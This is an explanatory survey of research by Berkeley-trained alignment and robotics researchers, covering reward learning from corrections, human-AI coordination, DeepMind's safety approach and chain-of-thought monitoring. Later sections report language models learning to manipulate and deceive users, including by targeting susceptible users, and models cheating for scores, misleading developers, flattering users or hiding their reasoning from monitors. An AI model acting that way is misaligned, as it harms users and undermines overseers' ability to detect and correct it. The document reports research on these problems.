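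Suppose a robot is carrying a cup of coffee and has two features, height above the table and tilt. Its weights are 0 for height and −1 for tilt, so it tries to keep the cup level but doesn't care how high it is. The planned path has a total height of 8 and a total tilt of 1. Someone pushes the arm down, which also tips the cup a little, and the corrected path has totals of 5 and 2. With α = 0.1, the new weights are

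height: 0 + 0.1 × (5 − 8) = −0.3

tilt: −1 + 0.1 × (2 − 1) = −0.9

The robot will now carry the cup lower, as the person wanted, but it has also wrongly learned to give slightly less weight to avoiding coffee spills.

Ten people from Berkeley, all with technical backgrounds, tested the method on a real robot arm. They had to make the arm keep a cup upright, carry it closer to the table or move it around a laptop instead of over it. The learning arm needed less force and less contact time than an arm that returned to its original path, and it did the tasks better. On a seven-point scale, people gave it 5.1 for understanding what they wanted and the other arm 1.7. But they did not find it more predictable, and one said it sometimes seemed to "fall into another mode" after a hard push.

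The test was easier than working in an ordinary household would be. The researchers chose the goal and showed participants the path they should aim for. The robot also had only two features for each task, its speed and the one that needed correcting, so it had little chance to learn the wrong thing from a correction.

In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) addressed the accidental changes. Their robot treats each push as a correction to only one feature, and updates the weight of the feature that best matches the push. In the coffee example, height changed by 3 and tilt by 1, so the robot would change the height weight to −0.3 and leave the tilt weight at −1. This works well if people correct one feature at a time, but someone who wants the cup both lower and more level may have to push twice.

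### Knowing when the model is wrong

Updating one feature at a time doesn't help if the robot's model lacks the feature the person cares about. Suppose someone pushes the arm away from their face, and the push also lowers the cup. If the model includes only height and tilt, the robot will infer that the person wants the cup lower.

In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues had a robot estimate how well any combination of its features could explain a person's correction. If none explains it well, the robot learns little from it. This reduced unintended learning in an in-person study with a robot arm. But the robot still doesn't know what the person wanted, so they may have to keep pushing it.

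Fisac also co-wrote that paper, and he and Bajcsy used a similar idea to predict people's movements in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018), written with colleagues. The robot continually re-estimates β, the person's reliability. It can separate β from the rewards because it keeps the reward function fixed. Fisac, Bajcsy and their colleagues thank Smitha Milli for advice on this part of the method.

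For example, a robot sees someone crossing a room and assumes they are heading for the door. At each step they can go straight towards it or to the side, and going straight is better by 1. The robot assigns a 90% probability to β being 3, which would make the person go straight 95% of the time. It assigns the other 10% to β being 0, which would make them choose at random and go straight 50% of the time. It therefore predicts a 91% chance that their next step will be straight.

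The person then steps sideways to avoid a puddle that the robot hasn't detected. That step is about a tenth as likely if β is 3 as it is if β is 0, so the robot's confidence that β is 3 falls to 46%. After another sideways step, it falls to 7%. The robot now estimates only a 53% chance that the person will go straight next. Since the person could be in many more places a few seconds later, the robot keeps further away.

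A robot with β fixed at 3 would keep predicting that the person was about to turn back towards the door, and might move into their path. The adaptive robot can avoid this mistake without detecting the puddle. The extra safety makes it less efficient, though, because it has to allow more room around anyone whose behaviour it can't explain. Researchers are still developing the approach. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) cites the 2018 paper and uses specialized computation to make the predictions faster.

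### People who teach and robots that expect it

The methods so far treat people as trying to complete a task or fix a mistake. But people who know a robot is learning from them may also choose actions that make their goal clear. In 2017, Fisac and colleagues' *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* combined the assistance game with psychologists' work on how teachers choose examples. In the combined model, the person is "pedagogic", acting partly to teach, and the robot is "pragmatic", taking this into account.

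Suppose a person and a robot are building either a tower or a wall. A square block works equally well for both, but a long block works only for the wall. The robot begins 80% sure the person wants a wall, but the person wants a tower and picks up a square block.

A robot using standard inference assumes that someone building a tower would always pick the square block and someone building a wall would pick it half the time. When the person picks the square block, the robot's confidence in the tower rises from 20% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or 33%. It still rates a wall as more likely, even though picking that block was the clearest way for the person to signal a tower.

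A pragmatic robot considers what the person could have done instead. Someone who wanted a wall and was trying to teach the robot would have picked the long block, which is just as useful and makes the goal clear. So if the person picks the square block, the robot concludes that they want a tower, whatever it believed beforehand.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved in 2026 that, in a certain class of assistance games, one round of this reasoning is enough to reach the best joint strategy. Their algorithm computes the strategy directly, and the person can convey and achieve any goal regardless of the robot's initial belief. This fixes the failure in their block-building example, where a standard robot finished the wrong structure.

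But the pragmatic robot can be badly wrong about the goal if the person isn't teaching. Someone who wants a wall might pick up a square block simply because it is closer. The pragmatic robot would be certain that they wanted a tower, whereas the standard robot would still rate a wall as more likely. A robot used by untrained people would need some way to detect when they aren't teaching, perhaps by tracking its confidence in the model, as in the 2018 work.

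### Their groups and students

Fisac's recent work at Princeton is the most direct continuation of a Berkeley project. The 2026 proof develops the 2017 idea, mainly by moving from modelling how people teach to establishing what a robot can guarantee if they do. His group has also worked on human feedback for language models, studying a form of RLHF in which evaluators see a simulated outcome before they judge a model's advice.

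At MIT, Bobu works on what to do when a robot lacks a feature that matters, a problem that the method in her 2018 paper could detect but not solve. During her PhD, she published *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2021), in which people teach the robot a missing feature, and a 2023 paper with Rohin Shah and others on learning features from people's judgements of which behaviours are similar. She describes the aim as "shared representations", meaning that the robot and the person represent the task using the same features. *Open-Universe Assistance Games*, her 2025 paper with Hadfield-Menell's group, continues this work but uses a language model to propose what is missing.

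Bajcsy's later work at Berkeley treated a robot's learning as a physical process, so that engineers could calculate what it might learn from people and how quickly. She directs the Intent Lab at Carnegie Mellon, where her group has moved from predicting people's paths to setting safety constraints inside learned world models. Robots use these models to predict the effects of their actions. This extends safety beyond collisions, but the constraints are only as good as the model's predictions. Two of her former doctoral students now work on autonomous driving, Ravi Pandya at Nuro and Ran Tian at Nvidia.

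Losey's group at Virginia Tech still works on questions close to those he studied at Berkeley, including how robots can learn from ordinary users' imperfect corrections. The 2025 driving study at the university instead examines how people adapt to the robot over time.

Sadigh's group at Stanford has moved furthest from modelling people. Titles on Sadigh's publication list concern reinforcement learning, learning tasks from a few demonstrations, and using vision-language models to help robots handle objects, all of which are mainly about making robots more capable. But the group's 2025 papers also include *ProVox*, on robots that adapt to their human partner and plan ahead to help.

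Her group, Stanford ILIAD, is also the best documented source of a second generation. It lists 13 former doctoral students and postdocs with their next jobs. Three became professors: Erdem Bıyık at the University of Southern California, Losey at Virginia Tech and Yuchen Cui at UCLA. Minae Kwon and Andy Shih went to Anthropic, and two others went to Google DeepMind. Of the other six, two went into finance and four joined robotics or software organizations.

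Some members of Sadigh's group went on to Berkeley or to work with other InterACT alumni. Bıyık went to Berkeley as a postdoc, and Jerry He and Vivek Myers left for PhDs there in 2019 and 2022, respectively. Yilin Wu finished a master's degree with the group in 2023 and is now one of Bajcsy's doctoral students.

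## Rohin Shah at Google DeepMind, Micah Carroll at OpenAI, and others outside universities

At Berkeley, Rohin Shah, Micah Carroll and Lawrence Chan studied how AI can learn from people. They then left university research to work on large AI models. Their early papers used simple simulated rooms and a cooking game.

### The vase and the purple door

People who give a robot a task rarely list everything it should leave alone. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues argued in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) that the robot could often work this out by looking around, because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

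In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. But Alice has been using the room for some time and the vase is still intact. If she didn't care about it, she would probably have broken it by now, so the robot goes around it.

Suppose Alice has two equally good routes across the room, one of which goes through the vase. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes each route half the time. If she does care, she takes the clear route 95% of the time. The robot starts with even odds. If it knows that she has crossed the room once and sees that the vase is intact, it becomes 66% confident that she cares (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.5)). If the vase is still intact after five crossings, it is 96% confident. It learns much less about carpets, because they look the same whether or not she likes walking on them.

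In general, the robot considers each possible reward function θ and adds up the probabilities of all the pasts that would have led to the room as it is now:

P(room now | θ) = Σ P(past | θ)

It uses the noisily rational model to calculate how likely Alice was to act in each of these ways. It then searches for the θ that makes the room's current state most likely, and adds the resulting reward function to the one the engineer wrote.

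Shah and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments against two methods that penalize a robot for changing things. All three methods protected the vase. In a harder test, the robot's instructions mentioned only the door, but a toy train would stop without a new battery. One of Alice's two batteries was gone and the train was still running, so the robot inferred that she wanted the train to run and put in the remaining battery. The other two methods treated using the battery as a side effect to avoid.

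The method failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing and broke it. The method also required knowing in advance how everything in the environment worked and which features might matter. Shah and colleagues acknowledged that this was unrealistic.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a 2020 paper by Jeon, Milli and Dragan, placed the idea in a more general framework. It treats the state of the room as a choice Alice has made, much like an answer to a question or a push on a robot's arm.

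### Cooking with a stranger

AI systems learned to beat experts at games such as Go largely by playing against copies of themselves. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues asked whether training this way would also produce good teammates for humans.

They expected it not to, because mistakes have different effects in the two kinds of game. In their competitive example, the AI chooses a move that should earn it 3 points, and gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, it chooses a move that would earn both players 8 if its partner made the best reply, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1.

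The researchers built a simple version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it for 20 points. It had five kitchens. Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide, and in Coordination Ring they have to move around a loop without blocking each other. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is faster at different tasks. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can make a soup alone, and in Counter Circuit, the cooks do best by passing onions across a counter instead of carrying them around it.

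For each kitchen, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people. They trained a model on half of the data to predict a person's next move, and then trained an AI to play with that model. They used the other half to build a second model of a person for testing. Agents trained with copies of themselves, or with a population of other AI agents, did very well with their usual partners but much worse with this simulated person. The AI trained with the human model did better.

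Sixty people recruited online then played all five kitchens, each with one type of AI. The AI trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than both others. It did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. In some cases, people scored higher with it than pairs of people did together.

In Coordination Ring, the other agents moved as if everyone would go around in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, they used only one of the two pots, and stood waiting for a soup while their partner filled the other. People learned to work around some of these rigid habits, which may be why the differences were smaller than in the simulation.

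A poor model of a person can also hurt an AI's performance. A planning program got stuck in loops when the researchers gave it a slightly wrong human model. The AI trained with the human model also had a smaller advantage in the Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit layouts, where the model predicted people badly.

The human model that Carroll and colleagues used behaved more erratically than a trained agent, so it may have helped just by exposing the AI to more situations. They thought this unlikely, but later work gives the explanation some support. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), a team from Sadigh's group trained an AI with artificial partners that had deliberately different habits. When 25 people played Coordination Ring, this AI was the only one of four agents to beat the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner.

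Training an AI with partners who have varied habits may not prepare it for people who want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. An AI trained with a varied group of artificial partners ignored this preference and helped make worthless soups of onions and tomatoes. It had learned to work with partners who made the highest-scoring soup in different ways, but not with someone who wanted a different soup.

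### Shah's work at DeepMind

During his PhD, Shah also wrote the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly summary of AI alignment research. It had over 600 subscribers when CHAI published its undated profile of him, *Rohin Shah*. He now leads DeepMind's work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people.

Rohin Shah's team at Google DeepMind can't veto a model's release. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he said that if he thought a model was unsafe, he would tell his manager, Dragan, who now also co-leads the later stages of Gemini's training. If she agreed, she would recommend against releasing it, but senior executives would decide.

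*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah and many DeepMind colleagues, focuses on the risks that people will use AI to do harm and that AI will pursue goals its developers didn't intend. To prevent misuse, they propose testing models for dangerous abilities, controlling access to them and protecting them from theft. To address unintended goals, they propose that developers first try to train the model well, using AI to help people judge work that is too hard to check alone. In case this fails, developers would also limit what the model can do and monitor its behaviour.

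The second layer differs greatly from the assistance game, because limits and monitoring are supposed to work even if the model has the wrong goal. Carey's proposed shutdown module had the same purpose. Shah told 80,000 Hours that, in the medium term, DeepMind's argument that Gemini was safe from misalignment would probably rely on this kind of protection.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Developers can monitor a language model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. In *The case for reasoning transparency*, a 2026 essay for the DeepMind Institute, Shah and Dragan argue that this lets developers watch for scheming and deception, and that developers should try to preserve this ability. Both had contributed to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which described the opportunity as "new and fragile".

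Shah explained in the interview why he thought it would last for some time. A transformer, the design behind most language models, processes information through a fixed number of layers. Information from a later layer can return to an earlier one only through the words the model writes, so the model can't do a long series of reasoning steps without writing some of them down. Designs that allowed more hidden steps would be harder to train efficiently, because modern chips are fast mainly when they do many calculations at once.

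A model could still start writing in a way people can't understand. Shah thought this was unlikely to happen soon, because models first learn to reason from huge amounts of human writing, and the reinforcement learning that follows is too inefficient to teach them a new language. His median estimate was that monitoring would remain useful for about four or five years.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that models were usually easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not seem to make monitoring much harder. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could sometimes match a larger one and be easier to monitor, but it cost more to run.

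Newer models may be harder to monitor. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that, according to safety researchers, OpenAI's Astra did less of its reasoning in visible text. This is consistent with Shah's argument, which applies only to tasks that need more steps than a model can do internally. But if models can do harder tasks without writing out their reasoning, monitors will miss more.

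### Is catastrophic misalignment likely?

In an interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025 and released in 2026, Shah said it is plausible that AI will cause a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong goals, but that he has seen no convincing argument that this will happen by default. He had been fairly optimistic for years. In an older interview, *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, he gave a 90% chance that things would go well without additional safety work, although readers disagreed about which bad outcomes the figure covered.

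One of his reasons is that he expected developers to train models on tasks lasting at most a week or a month. Developers may accidentally reward a model for deceiving them, but the model would most naturally learn to cheat for a high score within the time given for the task. Taking over the world would make sense only for a model with much longer-term goals. Shah doesn't rule out that training on short tasks could produce such goals, but he doesn't think people should expect it.

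He was also unconvinced by examples of models scheming. Some looked to him like a model playing an evil AI from science fiction. In others, a model misled its developers to protect an arguably good value, such as refusing to help with something harmful.

Finally, he expects many problems to appear early enough for researchers to work on them. He acknowledges that a model might behave well until it is powerful enough to take over, so safety methods must keep working beyond that point. He doesn't take much comfort from how well current models behave, because the problems that first worried him involve models whose reasoning people can't follow.

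There is some tension in Shah's position, because if good behaviour now is weak evidence about much more capable models, success at fixing today's problems may be weak evidence too. Shah answers that researchers can already practise overseeing models and studying how they work internally. His team tries to prepare for problems between three months and five years ahead, and he says that slowing down or pausing would be an option if the team wasn't ready.

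MIRI strongly disagrees. MIRI's *The Problem* describes human extinction as "the default outcome" unless governments stop development of this technology. In the interview, Shah said that Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments persuaded him that misaligned goals were plausible, but not that they were extremely likely. He declined to discuss the arguments in detail because he felt that answering one part always led to another.

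Shah said that good scientific evidence of danger would do the most to make a pause possible. Since then, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some training after a series of misalignment incidents, and several researchers and industry leaders have come to favour slowing AI development soon. But Cotra warns that the evidence is hard to interpret, since a model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to pass them.

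Shah's preferred way of holding companies to account has the same problem. He opposes firm safety commitments, partly because expert opinion changes. For example, researchers once wanted to train models on more writing about alignment, but many now want to remove it from training data so that models don't learn to imitate malicious AI or evade safeguards. He would rather have outside experts examine what companies do. Cotra also sees a role for outside experts, but points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control.

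### AI that changes what people want

Reward learning usually assumes that people's preferences stay the same while an AI learns them. Before he joined OpenAI, Carroll wrote on his own page that he was interested in how preferences, values and beliefs change and how AI may affect them.

Suppose a video app has a user who likes chess. The app can keep showing chess videos, which the user rates 5 out of 10, or gradually get the user interested in celebrity gossip, which they will eventually rate 8. If the app maximizes ratings over a long period, it will change the user's taste. The user may have objected to this beforehand, but they will be happier with the videos afterwards.

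In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues modelled people's preferences as a reward function that can change over time, partly because of the AI's actions. They showed that methods which assume fixed preferences can reward an AI for influencing people in ways they don't want. Planning over a shorter period can help, because the AI benefits from changing someone's taste only after some time, but it doesn't fully solve the problem.

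They then compared eight ways of defining what the AI should aim for, and found that each either allowed some unwanted influence or made the AI too cautious. For example, an app that always follows the user's original preferences won't change their interest in chess, but it may also refuse to help them learn to enjoy something new, even if they would later be glad of it.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users in settings that included therapy-like conversations, booking help and political questions. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better feedback. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, models learned to recognize and target them while behaving normally with everyone else.

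Even such a small group can matter. Suppose 60 out of 100 users approve of a normal answer, while a manipulative answer wins over the 2 susceptible users but only 10% of the other 98. Giving everyone the manipulative answer earns about 12 approvals. Giving it only to the 2 susceptible users, and the normal answer to everyone else, earns 60.8 on average. Training will favour this slight improvement, but a developer looking at average ratings or a small sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

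Further safety training and using another model to filter out bad answers helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show how often this would happen with real people. A milder problem has occurred in practice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made it too flattering and agreeable, and later said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

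Carroll's page lists no research from his time at OpenAI, so it is unclear whether he is continuing this work there.

### Chan, Reddy and the methods that carried over

Chan studied what happens when a robot misunderstands human irrationality. In *Human Irrationality: Both Bad and Good for Reward Inference* (2021), he, Andrew Critch and Dragan found that treating consistently biased people as noisily rational could be worse than learning nothing from them. But a bias that the robot understands can be informative. Suppose someone sticks with their usual café unless another is much better. If they switch, the robot learns that they strongly prefer the new one, whereas a rational person would switch for even a slight improvement. At METR, Chan co-wrote *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which estimated that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success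 rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

Reddy worked on AI that helps people without first working out their goal. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), he, Dragan and Levine trained an AI to predict which actions were likely to turn out badly, given the situation and the person's commands. It ruled those out and chose the remaining action closest to the person's command. They tested it with 12 people playing a video game and 4 flying a real drone. In a later project with DeepMind researchers, Reddy built an AI that generated possible behaviours for people to judge, so that it could learn what to avoid without trying anything dangerous.

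Some of these methods transfer easily to language models. Developers still use the noisily rational formula to learn from people's comparisons, and Carroll's manipulation study used simulated people for much the same reason as the *Overcooked* study, to see how an AI would behave before real people used it. Hand-written lists of features have mostly disappeared, because language models learn about human preferences from text and feedback. The idea that an AI will be safe if it correctly infers what one person wants has mostly disappeared too. Shah's team at DeepMind still tries to teach models good goals, but also plans for the possibility that this will fail.
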